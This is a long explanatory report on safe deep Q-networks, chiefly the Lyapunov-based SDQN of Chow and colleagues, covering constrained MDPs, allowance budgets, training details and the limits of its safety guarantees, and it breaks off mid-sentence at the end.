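# Safe deep Q-networks as a baseline for constrained exploration: how they work and where they fall short

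## What is a safe deep Q-network, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a program that learns by trial and error which action is worth most in each situation. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. A safe deep Q-network is a DQN modified to also limit dangerous actions. DQNs became known for playing video games, where mistakes do no real harm. Researchers built the safe versions for machines such as cars and robots, whose mistakes can do lasting damage, including while the program is still learning.

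*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) tests its algorithms on a 25-by-25 grid that illustrates the basic terms. A robotic vehicle starts in one corner and must reach a destination on the opposite edge. About 30% of the terrain is filled with obstacles, which the vehicle can drive over but should avoid. The vehicle's cell is the *state*, and a move to one of the four neighbouring cells is an *action*. On each move, the vehicle has a 0.05 probability of slipping into a random neighbouring cell. An *episode* is one run, which ends when the vehicle arrives or after 200 moves. A *policy* gives the probability that the agent (here, the vehicle) chooses each action in each state. Each move subtracts 1 point and arrival adds 1000. The total over the episode is the *return*, so a vehicle that arrives after 40 moves has a return of 960.

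### How a deep Q-network learns

The agent needs an estimate of how good each move is in each cell. The *Q-function* supplies it: Q(s, a) is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. With the correct Q-function in hand, the agent only has to pick the move with the highest value. Q-learning builds up the function from a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, by which the value of a move must equal its immediate reward plus the value of the best move from wherever it leads. After each move the algorithm computes a target,

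$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

and shifts Q(s, a) towards it. Here r is the reward for the move, s′ is the new state, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the vehicle makes an ordinary move (reward −1) into a cell whose best move has an estimated value of 900. With γ at 0.99 the target is −1 + 0.99 × 900 = 890. If the old estimate was 850, it was 40 too low, and the update raises it part of the way. The 900 is an estimate too, of course. Q-learning corrects guesses with slightly better guesses.

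With 625 cells and four moves, the whole Q-function fits in a table of 2,500 numbers. A table is little use when the state is a picture, because the agent will rarely see the same picture twice and a table carries nothing over from one picture to a similar one. A DQN replaces the table with a neural network. The network takes in the state and returns one value per action, and training adjusts its weights to shrink the squared gap between Q(s, a) and the target. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such networks on the raw pixels of seven Atari games. The networks beat all earlier methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three.

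This kind of training can be unstable, and two techniques make it more stable. The first is the *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. At every step, the algorithm trains on a random batch from the buffer. Mnih and colleagues explain that successive transitions are too similar to make good training data, and that random sampling reduces this similarity within a batch. The buffer also lets the algorithm use a single transition in many updates. The second technique is the *target network*, a copy of the network used only to compute the targets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes updating this copy at regular intervals and keeping it fixed in between. Without the copy, every update to the network would also change the targets used to train it.

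The last part, random exploration, determines how the agent acts while it learns. An agent that always took the action with the highest current value might never discover a good action that it had underrated early on. So a DQN picks a random action with probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise takes the one with the highest value. Mnih and colleagues started ε at 1, which makes every action random, lowered it to 0.1 over the first million frames, and kept it there for the rest of training.

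### Errors that the agent cannot undo

A plain DQN with ε-greedy exploration chooses its random moves without regard to danger. Suppose a vehicle makes 40 moves along a cliff road, and at each step one of the four possible moves leads over the edge. With ε at 0.1, the chance of a random move over the edge is 0.1 / 4 = 0.025 per step, and the chance of at least one such move over 40 steps is about 64%. This holds even if the network already has an accurate estimate of how bad the edge is, because the random moves ignore it. Early in training the network has no such estimate anyway, since a plain DQN learns the value of a fall from falling.

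In a simulator, the programmer can reset the vehicle and continue training. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, expected training to move into the real world because some things, including human behaviour, are hard to simulate well. No such reset is available there, yet conventional algorithms assume that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this assumption often fails in practice because an agent cannot recover on its own from a catastrophic action.

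Ray and colleagues reject a definition of safety that forbids every irreversible action, because some irreversible actions are good, though they allow that avoiding such actions is a good rule of thumb for some robots. Somebody therefore has to specify which events count as harm. The simplest approach is then to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever one of these events occurs, but Ray and colleagues see two problems with this. First, nobody can work out before training which size of penalty will produce which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to accept the harm, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy doesn't limit the harm done during training.

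### A budget for harm

The usual alternative keeps harm in a separate account. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) is a decision problem with two running totals. One is the reward or cost of the task. The other is the *constraint cost*, a number that the designer charges for each harmful event; in the grid, Chow and colleagues charge 1 for each time step that the vehicle spends on an obstacle. The designer also sets a *budget*, d₀, which is the largest total constraint cost that a policy may incur per episode, on average. The problem is then to find the policy that does the task best within the budget:

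$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c(x_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} d(x_t)\Big] \le d_0.$$

Here π is the policy, xₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, c is the task cost, d is the constraint cost, and 𝔼 is the average over many episodes from the same starting cell. A policy that meets the condition is *feasible*. The grid normally uses d₀ = 5, so the vehicle should arrive in as few moves as it can while being on obstacles for an average of at most five steps per episode.

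The "min" appears because Chow and colleagues write the task as a cost to minimise, while most texts write it as a reward to maximise. The two versions are equivalent, with c = −r, but the change of sign affects all the formulas. Their Q-learning takes the minimum over actions instead of the usual maximum, and a low Q-value marks a good action. The constraint cost has the same sign in both conventions.

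The standard way to solve a CMDP is the *Lagrangian method*, which gives constraint cost a weight, λ. For any fixed λ, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a single combined cost, c + λd, which an ordinary algorithm such as a DQN can work on. The method then raises λ when the policy exceeds its limit on constraint cost and lowers λ when the policy stays below it. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) does this after every episode with the rule λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d₀)), where C is the episode's constraint cost, d₀ is the limit and α is a step size. With α at 0.1 and a limit of 5, an episode with a constraint cost of 12 adds 0.7 to λ. The exact version of this procedure has been proven to converge eventually to the best feasible policy. Chow and colleagues accept the proofs but object that there is no general guarantee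 of how fast the procedure converges, that alternating between updates to the policy and λ can become numerically unstable, and that the policies along the way may exceed the limit. The last defect matters most for an agent that learns outside a simulator, because it has to carry out those policies to learn from them, and λ rises only after the harm has happened.

### Three standards of safety

A feasible policy can still have episodes that exceed the budget. Suppose, ignoring random slips, that the grid offers a short route over eight obstacle cells and a long route over two. A policy that chooses each route with equal probability has an average constraint cost of (8 + 2) / 2 = 5. This exactly meets the budget of 5, but half of the episodes exceed it by three. The policy still counts as safe under the CMDP, which only requires the average cost to stay within budget. Chow and colleagues describe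 the grid task as passing through obstacles at most d₀ times, which sounds stricter than the formula they solve.

Someone responsible for individual episodes would want a policy that is *rarely over budget in any one episode*. This means the probability that an episode's total exceeds d₀ must stay below some small number, say 0.01. The policy with two routes fails badly because its probability is 0.5. A budget on the average gives only a little control over the worst episodes. Constraint costs are never negative, so by Markov's inequality the probability that an episode costs C or more is at most d₀ / C. With a budget of 5, as many as one episode in ten could cost 50.

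The strictest standard, *never in a forbidden state*, requires that with probability 1 the agent enters none of the states on a list. Wachi and colleagues connect limits of this sort, which hold with certainty at every step, with planetary exploration and medical treatment. In the grid, neither route meets the standard, and no other policy can, because a run of unlucky slips can carry the vehicle onto an obstacle however carefully it drives. A designer can ask only for a low probability of contact there.

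A CMDP can express that request. The probability of touching an obstacle at least once is never higher than the average number of touches, so a budget of 0.01 touches per episode also limits that probability to 1%. Chow and colleagues give an exact conversion by adding a marker to the state that records whether the vehicle has already touched an obstacle, and assigning a cost only to the first touch. The average constraint cost then equals the probability of ever touching an obstacle, and d₀ becomes a number between 0 and 1. So the formalism is less lax than the two-route example makes it look. How strict it is depends heavily on what the designer assigns a cost to and how small the budget is. A budget of 5 touches, for example, puts no useful limit on the chance of the first.

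### One name, several algorithms

At least five algorithms are called "safe DQN" or a close variant, and others serve the same purpose under other names. The oldest described here, the SDQN of Chow and colleagues, uses a Lyapunov function (an upper bound on future constraint cost for each state) to turn the single budget for the episode into a limit at every state. The Constrained DQN of *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020) removes unsafe actions before the agent compares their values, a technique called action masking. *Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning* (2020) uses the errors between Q-values and their targets to make deep Q-learning safer.

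Several later versions use a separate network, called a safety critic, to estimate danger. In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), the critic estimates the probability of future failure after an action. *How to Learn from Risk* (Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues, 2022) presents a "SafeDQN" for driving that trains one network on reward and another on constraint cost, then combines the two using a learned weight on the cost. The "SafeDQN" for air traffic control in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility* (2022) adds a goal value to a safety value and requires the safety value to exceed a threshold.

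The remaining two change the reward. In the "Safe DQN" of *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), the state includes the constraint cost so far, and the algorithm cuts the reward once that total passes the limit. Girstl and colleagues built their "SafeDQN" as a baseline for their main method. It is the simplest form of the Lagrangian method, a single DQN trained on the reward minus a Lagrange multiplier times the constraint cost. Mutschler co-wrote both that paper and the one on driving, so the name can refer to different algorithms even within one researcher's work. Readers have to check which algorithm produced a score reported for "SafeDQN".

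SDQN is the best main case because its target is clearly stated. Chow and colleagues first solve the CMDP above for small problems with known rules, where they prove that if one policy is within the budget, the next one is too. This addresses the weak point of the Lagrangian method, which is that the agent can exceed the budget while it is still learning. SDQN replaces the exact quantities in their scheme with neural network estimates, and later researchers have compared their own methods against it.

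## How does SDQN decide which actions are allowed?

The budget covers a whole episode, but the agent chooses one action at a time, and whether a step onto an obstacle will break the budget depends on everything the agent does afterwards. The simplest solution is to divide the budget equally among the steps, which Chow and colleagues call the step-wise surrogate. With a budget of 5 and episodes of at most 200 steps, each step gets 5 / 200 = 0.025, so in every cell the probability that the next move ends on an obstacle must be 2.5% or less. Any policy that obeys this rule stays within the budget, but the agent can almost never drive over an obstacle on purpose, even though the budget allows five such steps.

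SDQN starts from a policy that is already feasible, which Chow and colleagues call the baseline policy. This report uses the term *reference policy* (π_B in the formulas) because "baseline" can also mean an algorithm used for comparison. At each state, SDQN calculates how far the agent may depart from the reference policy without pushing the episode's expected constraint cost over the budget. Together, these departures form a new policy, which later becomes the reference policy.

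### From one budget to a limit at every state

SDQN decides which actions are allowed using a *Lyapunov function*, a tool from control theory that engineers use to show that a system settles down. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) defines it as a function that is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else, and that never increases as the system moves. For example, the energy of a pendulum with friction can only fall, so the pendulum cannot swing higher and higher.

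In SDQN the quantity that runs down is future harm. The Lyapunov function L gives each state x an upper bound on the constraint cost still to come. It must never be negative, it must be zero once the episode has ended, and it must satisfy two further conditions:

$$L(x_0) \le d_0, \qquad d(x) + \sum_a \pi_B(a \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, a)\, L(x') \;\le\; L(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ before the end.}$$

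Here x₀ is the starting state and P(x′ | x, a) is the probability that action a leads from x to x′. The first condition requires the bound at the start to be no higher than the budget. The second requires the constraint cost of the current state plus the average bound at the next state to be no higher than the current bound, so L must fall, on average, by at least that constraint cost at each step.

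The second condition concerns the reference policy. Now take any other policy π that satisfies the same inequality at every state, with the same L. Applying the inequality at the first state, then the second, and so on gives

$$d_0 \ge L(x_0) \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[d(x_0) + L(x_1)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[d(x_0) + d(x_1) + L(x_2)\big] \ge \dots \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t d(x_t)\Big].$$

The chain stops when the episode ends, because L is zero there. The right-hand side is then the expected constraint cost of π, so π is feasible. We can establish this by checking each state, without simulating π or adding up its costs.

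Reinforcement learning researchers had used Lyapunov functions before 2018, but Chow and colleagues objected that each function had to be designed by hand, without any principled guidance. Their method builds one from the reference policy.

### The per-step allowance

The most obvious choice for L is D(x), the reference policy's expected constraint cost from state x onwards. It meets both conditions, but it meets the second with equality, so the new policy can switch only to actions that don't raise the expected constraint cost. If the budget is 5 and the reference policy has an expected constraint cost of 3, the remaining 2 would go unused.

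Chow and colleagues therefore add a small fictitious charge, ε(x), to the constraint cost of every state:

$$L(x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(d(x_t) + \varepsilon(x_t)\big) \;\Big|\; \pi_B, x\Big].$$

"Per-step allowance" describes the purpose of ε better than its usual name, the auxiliary constraint cost. When the agent follows the reference policy, L now falls on average by d + ε at each step, while the condition only requires a fall of d. The difference, ε, is the extra expected harm that a new policy may add at that state. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, describe ε as tracking the largest constraint budget available for improving the policy.

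The allowance must not raise L(x₀) above the budget, so over an average episode of the reference policy the charges may add up to at most d₀ − D(x₀). If every state gets the same charge, the largest possible one is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{d_0 - D(x_0)}{\mathbb{E}[T]},$$

where 𝔼[T] is the expected length of an episode under the reference policy. If that length is 100 steps, the allowance is (5 − 3) / 100 = 0.02. The bound at the start is then 3 + 100 × 0.02 = 5, which is exactly the budget.

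A new policy gains nothing by delaying its arrival to collect more allowances. L includes 0.02 for every step the reference policy would still need, so moving to a cell ten steps further from the destination raises L by 0.2, which uses up ten allowances.

An equal charge at every state is not the only option. Ideally, the allowance would be just large enough to let the best feasible policy through, and Chow and colleagues derive a bound on it from the distance between that policy and the reference policy. But the best policy is what the algorithm is trying to find. They therefore look for the largest allowance instead, on the grounds that a larger one admits more policies and so has a better chance of admitting the best. This is a *linear programme*, an optimisation in which both the objective and the limits are weighted sums:

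$$\max_{\varepsilon \ge 0} \sum_x \varepsilon(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_x N(x)\,\varepsilon(x) \le d_0 - D(x_0),$$

where N(x) is the expected number of visits to x per episode under the reference policy.

Each unit of allowance at x uses N(x) units of the unused budget, so allowance uses the least budget where the reference policy rarely goes. The solution therefore puts the entire allowance on the least-visited state. If the reference policy visits that state 0.1 times per episode on average, the allowance there is 2 / 0.1 = 20. A constant allowance of 0.02 over 625 cells adds up to only 12.5, so concentrating the allowance gives a higher value of the programme's objective. This is still an odd use of the budget, because it gives the new policy the most freedom in a state that the agent reaches about once in ten episodes.

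SDQN uses the constant version. Chow and colleagues don't give a reason, but the practical case for it is strong. Finding the least-visited state requires the expected number of visits to every state. Calculating these exactly means inverting a matrix that has a row and a column for each state and is built from transition probabilities, which a learning agent doesn't know. When the states are pictures, there are too many to list. The constant version needs only two numbers, which networks can estimate: the reference policy's expected constraint cost and its expected episode length, both measured from the starting state.

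When the expected episode length is hard to compute, Chow and colleagues suggest dividing by the maximum length instead. In the example this gives 2 / 200 = 0.01, which halves the allowance and makes the algorithm more cautious. For tasks with a discount factor γ, the 2019 paper multiplies the remaining budget by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the allowance is again 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, because discounting at this rate is like having an episode of about 100 steps.

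### The exact methods behind SDQN

Chow and colleagues describe two algorithms that carry out this scheme without neural networks when the transition probabilities are known and there are few states.

*Safe policy iteration* starts with a feasible policy and computes its task cost and Lyapunov function at every state. Then, at each state, it picks the action probabilities with the lowest expected task cost among those that satisfy the Lyapunov condition. The result becomes the new reference policy, and the algorithm builds a new Lyapunov function for it. Each round can therefore move somewhat further from the initial policy than the last, as long as some of the budget remains.

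*Safe value iteration* repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to a table of Q-values instead of fully calculating each policy's task cost. It changes the equation only by restricting the minimum to action probabilities that satisfy the Lyapunov condition. After each round, it rebuilds the Lyapunov function from the policy implied by the updated table.

Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration both solve one small linear programme per state in every round. On the standard grid, that is 625 programmes with four unknowns each. On a larger grid of 60 by 60 cells, Chow and colleagues report about 25 seconds per round of policy optimisation. Safe policy iteration needed 60 rounds and safe value iteration about 200, or roughly 25 and 83 minutes. The established exact method, which solves the whole CMDP as a single linear programme, took more than 9,500 seconds (over two and a half hours).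 However, it returns the best feasible policy, while the two safe methods often, but not always, come close to it.

Chow and colleagues tested safe policy iteration and safe value iteration on the 25-by-25 grid with obstacle densities from 0 to 50%, starting from the policy with the lowest possible constraint cost. Safe policy iteration found feasible policies with good returns at every density. Safe value iteration also always stayed feasible and was nearly optimal when obstacles were sparse, but its returns got worse as the density rose, which Chow and colleagues attributed to numerical instability. The step-wise surrogate stayed feasible but barely improved on its starting policy.

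SDQN is the learned counterpart of safe value iteration, which is less reliable than safe policy iteration. The learned counterpart of safe policy iteration, SDPI, is in the same paper and trains its task-cost network on the current policy's actions.

### Three networks

A plain DQN has one Q-network (and a delayed copy for the targets). SDQN has three, each of which takes in a state and returns one number per action:

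- Q estimates the remaining task cost.
- Q_D estimates the remaining constraint cost, assuming that the agent follows the reference policy after this action.
- Q_T estimates the remaining number of steps under the same assumption.

The last two combine into the *state-action Lyapunov function*, which is the Lyapunov bound for taking action a in state x and following the reference policy from then on:

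$$Q_L(x, a) = Q_D(x, a) + \varepsilon\, Q_T(x, a).$$

A constant allowance also makes the total allowance easy to compute. It is ε times the number of remaining steps, so the algorithm needs no separate network for it.

Suppose that the vehicle reaches a cell where the reference policy always takes action a, the long way round. The networks estimate 30 further steps and 0.4 further obstacle contacts. Action b is a shortcut through rougher ground, with 20 further steps and 1.1 contacts. At an allowance of 0.02, the Lyapunov values are

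$$Q_L(a) = 0.4 + 0.02 \times 30 = 1.0, \qquad Q_L(b) = 1.1 + 0.02 \times 20 = 1.5.$$

*Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh, 2021) interprets the Q_T term as making the agent finish in fewer actions. The term does favour shorter routes, but the effect here is modest. The shortcut saves ten steps, which lowers its Lyapunov value by 0.2, while the extra contacts raise it by 0.7.

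SDQN computes the allowance from the same two networks. It evaluates Q_D and Q_T at the starting state, averages each over the reference policy's action probabilities there, and inserts the results into the formula for ε. An error in either network's estimate at that state therefore affects the limit at every other state. If the reference policy's true expected constraint cost were 4 and the network's estimate were 3, the agent would get an allowance of 0.02 everywhere instead of 0.01.

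### The choice at a single state

The Lyapunov condition can now take a form that the networks can check. L(x) is the average of Q_L over the reference policy's action probabilities. The left-hand side of the condition, for a new policy π, is the average of Q_L over π's probabilities minus ε, since Q_L includes one charge for the current step and the condition doesn't. Rearranging gives the limit in the linear programme that SDQN solves at each state:

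$$\min_{\pi} \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, Q(x, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \big(\pi(a \mid x) - \pi_B(a \mid x)\big)\, Q_L(x, a) \le \varepsilon.$$

The new action probabilities should minimize the task cost, but their average Lyapunov value may exceed the reference policy's by at most the allowance ε. If ε is zero or more, the reference policy's own probabilities meet this limit, so the agent can keep using them.

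In the example, let p be the probability of taking the shortcut b. The average Lyapunov value is (1 − p) × 1.0 + p × 1.5 = 1 + 0.5p. This can exceed the reference policy's average of 1.0 by at most 0.02, so 0.5p ≤ 0.02 and p ≤ 0.04. Since b is better for the task, the programme sets p to its maximum, and the new policy takes b with probability 0.04 and a with probability 0.96. If each remaining step has a task cost of 1 (the arrival reward is the same either way), the expected task cost drops from 30 to 0.96 × 30 + 0.04 × 20 = 29.6. A plain DQN would take the shortcut every time, for a task cost of 20.

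SDQN therefore sets how often each action is available, rather than classing it as allowed or forbidden. An action with a Lyapunov value of 1.02 or less would be available every time, and an action at 1.5 is available one time in 25. Availability depends only on the differences between the actions' values, so anything that adds the same amount to all of them, such as the constraint cost of the cell where the vehicle already stands, has no effect.

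Adding a third action can change the mixture. Let c be an extra-careful detour with 32 further steps and 0.16 contacts, so that its Lyapunov value is 0.16 + 0.02 × 32 = 0.8. It is worse for the task than a but safer, so mixing it in lets the programme choose the shortcut b more often. The best mixture takes b with probability 0.31 and c with probability 0.69, for an expected task cost of about 28.2, and never takes a. The agent therefore switches between its riskiest and its most careful option, which is allowed because the budget applies to the average, but may not be what a passenger would choose. With a single limit of this kind, the programme always has a solution that mixes at most two actions.

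A DQN has to make such choices for a batch of states at every training step, so speed matters. The appendix to the 2018 paper offers a smoother substitute for the linear programme. It adds a small reward for randomness, of strength τ, to the objective, and the solution then has a simple form:

$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{Q(x,a) + \lambda(x)\, Q_L(x,a)}{\tau}\right).$$

At each state, the algorithm only has to search for one number, λ(x), the weight on danger. With only actions a and b and τ = 1, a weight of about 26.4 gives b its 4% probability. The Lagrangian method uses a single λ for all states and adjusts it between episodes, whereas this algorithm calculates a separate weight for each state from its current estimates. As τ approaches zero, the solution approaches that of the linear programme.

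### The changed Q-learning target

All three networks learn from stored transitions, as in a DQN, but each transition holds the task cost c and the constraint cost d in place of a single reward. The targets are

$$\begin{aligned}
y_D &= d(x) + \sum_{a'} \pi_k(a' \mid x')\, Q_D(x', a'),\\
y_T &= 1 + \sum_{a'} \pi_k(a' \mid x')\, Q_T(x', a'),\\
y &= c(x, a) + \sum_{a'} \pi'(a' \mid x')\, Q(x', a').
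\end{aligned}$$

Here π_k is the current policy, which serves as the reference policy, and π′ solves the linear programme at x′. There is no discount factor because Chow and colleagues assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps.

The first two targets evaluate the reference policy. They use its current probabilities at x′, regardless of which action the agent took there, so transitions from older policies remain usable. The third target differs from that of ordinary Q-learning, which would take the lowest Q-value at x′. Suppose x′ is the cell from the example, with actions a and b, and the move into it costs 1. Ordinary Q-learning gives a target of 1 + 20 = 21, as if the agent could always take the shortcut, while SDQN gives 1 + 29.6 = 30.6. The limit at one cell therefore affects the value of every cell that leads to it, and the agent doesn't head for a shortcut it will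 rarely be allowed to take.

### From solved states to a policy network

The linear programme produces action probabilities for one state at a time, and its input includes the reference policy's probabilities at that state. Those probabilities came from an earlier programme, which needed a still earlier reference policy, and so on back to the start of training. An agent that stored only the Q-networks would have to solve this whole sequence of programmes again whenever it reached a new state. SDQN can avoid this by storing the policy in a table when there are few states, but it needs a fourth network to hold the policy when the states are images.

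SDQN trains this network by *policy distillation*, which is supervised learning with the solved probabilities as the correct answers. It reuses the solutions it found when it solved the programme at the next states in the batch to compute the target y. Training minimises the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the network's probabilities and the solved ones. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero if they are identical and about 0.69 if they have no action in common.

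The divergence can be small even when the policy far exceeds the allowance. Suppose the programme's answer is 96% for a and 4% for b, and the policy network learns 90% and 10%. The divergence is only about 0.007, but the average Lyapunov value exceeds the reference policy's by 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, which is two and a half times the allowance. The divergence treats all actions alike, so it gives no extra weight to mistakes on the dangerous ones.

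### How training episodes run

The pseudocode for SDQN begins with an empty replay buffer and a feasible policy π₀. At each step, the algorithm

1. draws an action from the current policy π_k, carries it out and stores the transition;
2. samples a batch of transitions, solves the linear programme at their next states and computes the three targets;
3. updates the three Q-networks;
4. distils the solved probabilities into the policy network, which gives π_{k+1}.

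SDQN refreshes its target networks at regular intervals. Its buffer is prioritised, so transitions with large errors between estimate and target carry more weight in later updates.

The first of these steps does not use ε-greedy exploration. (The ε in that method is a probability, unrelated to the allowance.) Neither the pseudocode nor the description of the experiments adds random actions to those of the policy. All the exploration comes from the policy's own probabilities, such as the 4% for the shortcut, and from any randomness in the starting policy. This avoids the blind random moves of the cliff-road example, but the agent gets little experience of actions that are limited to a small probability. In the example, it would try the shortcut on average about once in every 25 visits to the cell.

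The experiments differ from the pseudocode. In each iteration, Chow and colleagues collected one episode of 100 steps, although their description of the task gives a maximum of 200. They then performed ten training steps on batches of 128 transitions, sampled uniformly rather than by priority. They refreshed the target networks every 10 iterations but replaced the reference policy only every 50, or once per 5,000 steps of experience. The slower schedule presumably gives Q_D and Q_T time to become accurate for the current reference policy. Anyone who reimplements SDQN has to choose between the pseudocode and the experimental setup, so two faithful implementations may behave differently.

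The largest difference concerns the starting policy, π₀, which the pseudocode requires to be feasible. Jeddi and colleagues object that in many complex tasks nobody has such a policy, which limits where SDQN can be used. Chow and colleagues started the learning experiments from a randomised policy to make the tasks harder. On terrain where 30% of the cells are obstacles, a vehicle that wandered at random for 100 steps might spend about 30 of them on obstacles, far above a budget of 5, which would make the allowance negative. The limit at each state would then require the new policy to be safer than the reference policy. But where the reference policy already takes the action with the lowest Lyapunov value, no choice of probabilities satisfies the limit, and the pseudocode does not specify what the agent should do.

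## What does SDQN guarantee about dangerous actions?

No theorem covers SDQN. Chow and colleagues prove their safety results for the exact methods, safe policy iteration and safe value iteration, which require known transition probabilities and use no networks. SDQN's safety depends on how much of those proofs still applies when networks estimate the costs. It also depends on the budget, because even a perfect guarantee would only keep average harm within that budget.

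### What the proofs cover

Chow and colleagues' main result, which they call *consistent feasibility*, is that if the current policy is within the budget, the next one is too. The new policy satisfies the Lyapunov limit at every state, so it is feasible by the chain of inequalities given earlier. It can then become the next reference policy, and the same argument applies to the next update. The proof requires exact transition probabilities, exact costs and a feasible initial policy.

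| Algorithm | Stays within budget | Never gets worse at the task | Converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy iteration | Proof | Proof | Proof, with extra terms added to both optimisations |
| Safe value iteration | Proof | No claim | Proof |
| SDPI | Expected if network errors are low | Expected if network errors are low | No claim |
| SDQN | No stated result | No stated result | No stated result |

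The proofs are strongest for safe policy iteration, where they matter least. It can compute all its policies without moving the vehicle, so an unsafe policy along the way would hurt nobody. A learning agent has to carry out its intermediate policies, and for that case Chow and colleagues offer only a remark about SDPI, without specifying how low the errors must be. They did observe that SDQN stayed safe in their tests once it had found a safe policy, but Jeddi and colleagues found it safe only at the end of training.

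Consistent feasibility also applies only to episodes that begin at x₀. In the earlier example, the linear programme assigned an allowance of 20 to a state that the reference policy visits 0.1 times per episode. An agent that reaches this state may take an action that adds 20 expected obstacle contacts, four times the whole budget. This satisfies the constraint because 0.1 × 20 = 2, the amount of the budget that remained at the start.

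### When the allowed policies include the best one

A feasible policy can still be poor at the task. Chow and colleagues prove two theorems about when their method can find the best feasible policy, π\*. Both depend on what they call Assumption 1, which requires the reference policy to be close to π\* already. They measure closeness by the *total variation distance*, D_TV(x), which is half the sum of the differences between the two policies' action probabilities at state x. It is 0 if the policies are identical there and 1 if they have no action in common. Part of the assumption is

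$$\max_x D_{TV}(x) \;\le\; \frac{d_0 - D(x_0)}{2\,T^2 D_{\max}},$$

where T is the maximum episode length and D_max is the highest constraint cost of a single step.

On the standard grid, T is 200, D_max is 1 and d₀ is 5. Even if the reference policy never touches an obstacle, the right-hand side is 5 / 80,000 = 0.0000625. The reference policy may therefore differ from the best one in at most one choice in 16,000 at every state, including those the vehicle never reaches. The rest of the assumption tightens the limit further if some policy can accumulate a very high constraint cost. If a policy can stay on obstacles for all 200 steps, the permitted distance is zero.

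If Assumption 1 holds, the allowed policies include an optimal one (Theorem 1), and repeatedly applying the restricted Bellman equation leads to the best feasible value at x₀ (Theorem 2). Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is hard to verify, because doing so requires a good estimate of the distance to a policy that is not yet known.

The assumption also limits how much of the budget π\* can use, which they do not discuss. A small change in action probabilities can change the expected constraint cost by at most T² × D_max × max D_TV. Combined with the inequality above, this means that moving from the reference policy to π\* can use at most half of the unspent budget. If the reference policy costs 3 and the budget is 5, π\* costs at most 4. If the best feasible policy leaves some of the budget unspent, the budget isn't limiting its performance, because the agent could otherwise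 use a riskier, better-performing policy in a small share of episodes, improve its average result and still stay within 5. The theorems therefore apply only if the budget makes no difference to the best achievable result, or if the reference policy is already optimal.

Assumption 1 is a sufficient condition, so the allowed policies may include the best one even when the assumption fails. In the grid experiments, the exact methods often came close to the optimum, but Chow and colleagues state that neither method has an optimality guarantee.

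### What an average permits

Even if every policy is feasible, the constraint limits only the average cost per episode. Suppose the budget is 5 and each episode lasts 200 steps. A policy that is on an obstacle at every step in 2.5% of episodes, and never touches one in the rest, has an average constraint cost of 0.025 × 200 = 5, so it is feasible. Over 10,000 episodes, the vehicle would spend about 250 entirely on obstacles. A policy that spends exactly five steps on obstacles in every episode has the same average cost, and the constraint does not distinguish between the two.

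SDQN probably wouldn't learn the first policy, because spending 200 steps on obstacles doesn't help with the task. But its objective can favour milder versions. A shortcut that saves many steps but causes a lot of damage can be a good use of the budget if it is rarely taken, and the linear programme readily mixes a risky action with a safer one.

Wachi and colleagues list a stricter alternative that requires each episode's total to stay within the limit with probability 1. The policy with five contacts in every episode would meet this requirement, but the one whose episodes are terrible 2.5% of the time would not.

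### Limiting the chance of any disaster

If a single contact is a disaster, the designer can use the marker described earlier to count only the first one against the budget. Chow and colleagues call this a *reachability constraint*, because the budget then limits the probability of ever entering a hazardous state during an episode.

Capping each episode's contribution at 1 prevents many good episodes from masking a few terrible ones, but it also means that hazards after the first add nothing. This doesn't matter if the first contact destroys the vehicle, but if the vehicle survives, the agent has no reason to avoid further contacts in that episode.

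The limit also applies to each episode separately, so the risk accumulates over training. A limit of 1% allows an expected 100 disasters in 10,000 training episodes without violating the guarantee. An agent that uses the whole limit has about a 63% chance of at least one disaster in its first 100 episodes. To keep the chance of any disaster in all 10,000 below 1%, the designer could set the limit at one in a million per episode. But confirming such a rate with 95% confidence would take about three million episodes without a disaster, far more than the training itself.

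Designers can also go wrong by averaging over steps instead of episodes. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces a limit on the probability of danger with a limit on a cumulative average, and notes that meeting the average is necessary for safety but not sufficient. For example, an agent that is in danger for two steps of every 200-step episode is in danger only 1% of the time, yet no episode is safe. The paper shows that a strict enough limit on the average restores the original guarantee up to a chosen time horizon. In this example, limiting the average to 0.01 / 200 = 0.00005 per step keeps 99% of episodes free of danger.

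### How the guarantee fails

The proof can tolerate small errors, but they add up. If a new policy exceeds its limit by δ at every state, the chain of inequalities behind the proof gains an extra δ at every step, and the final bound becomes

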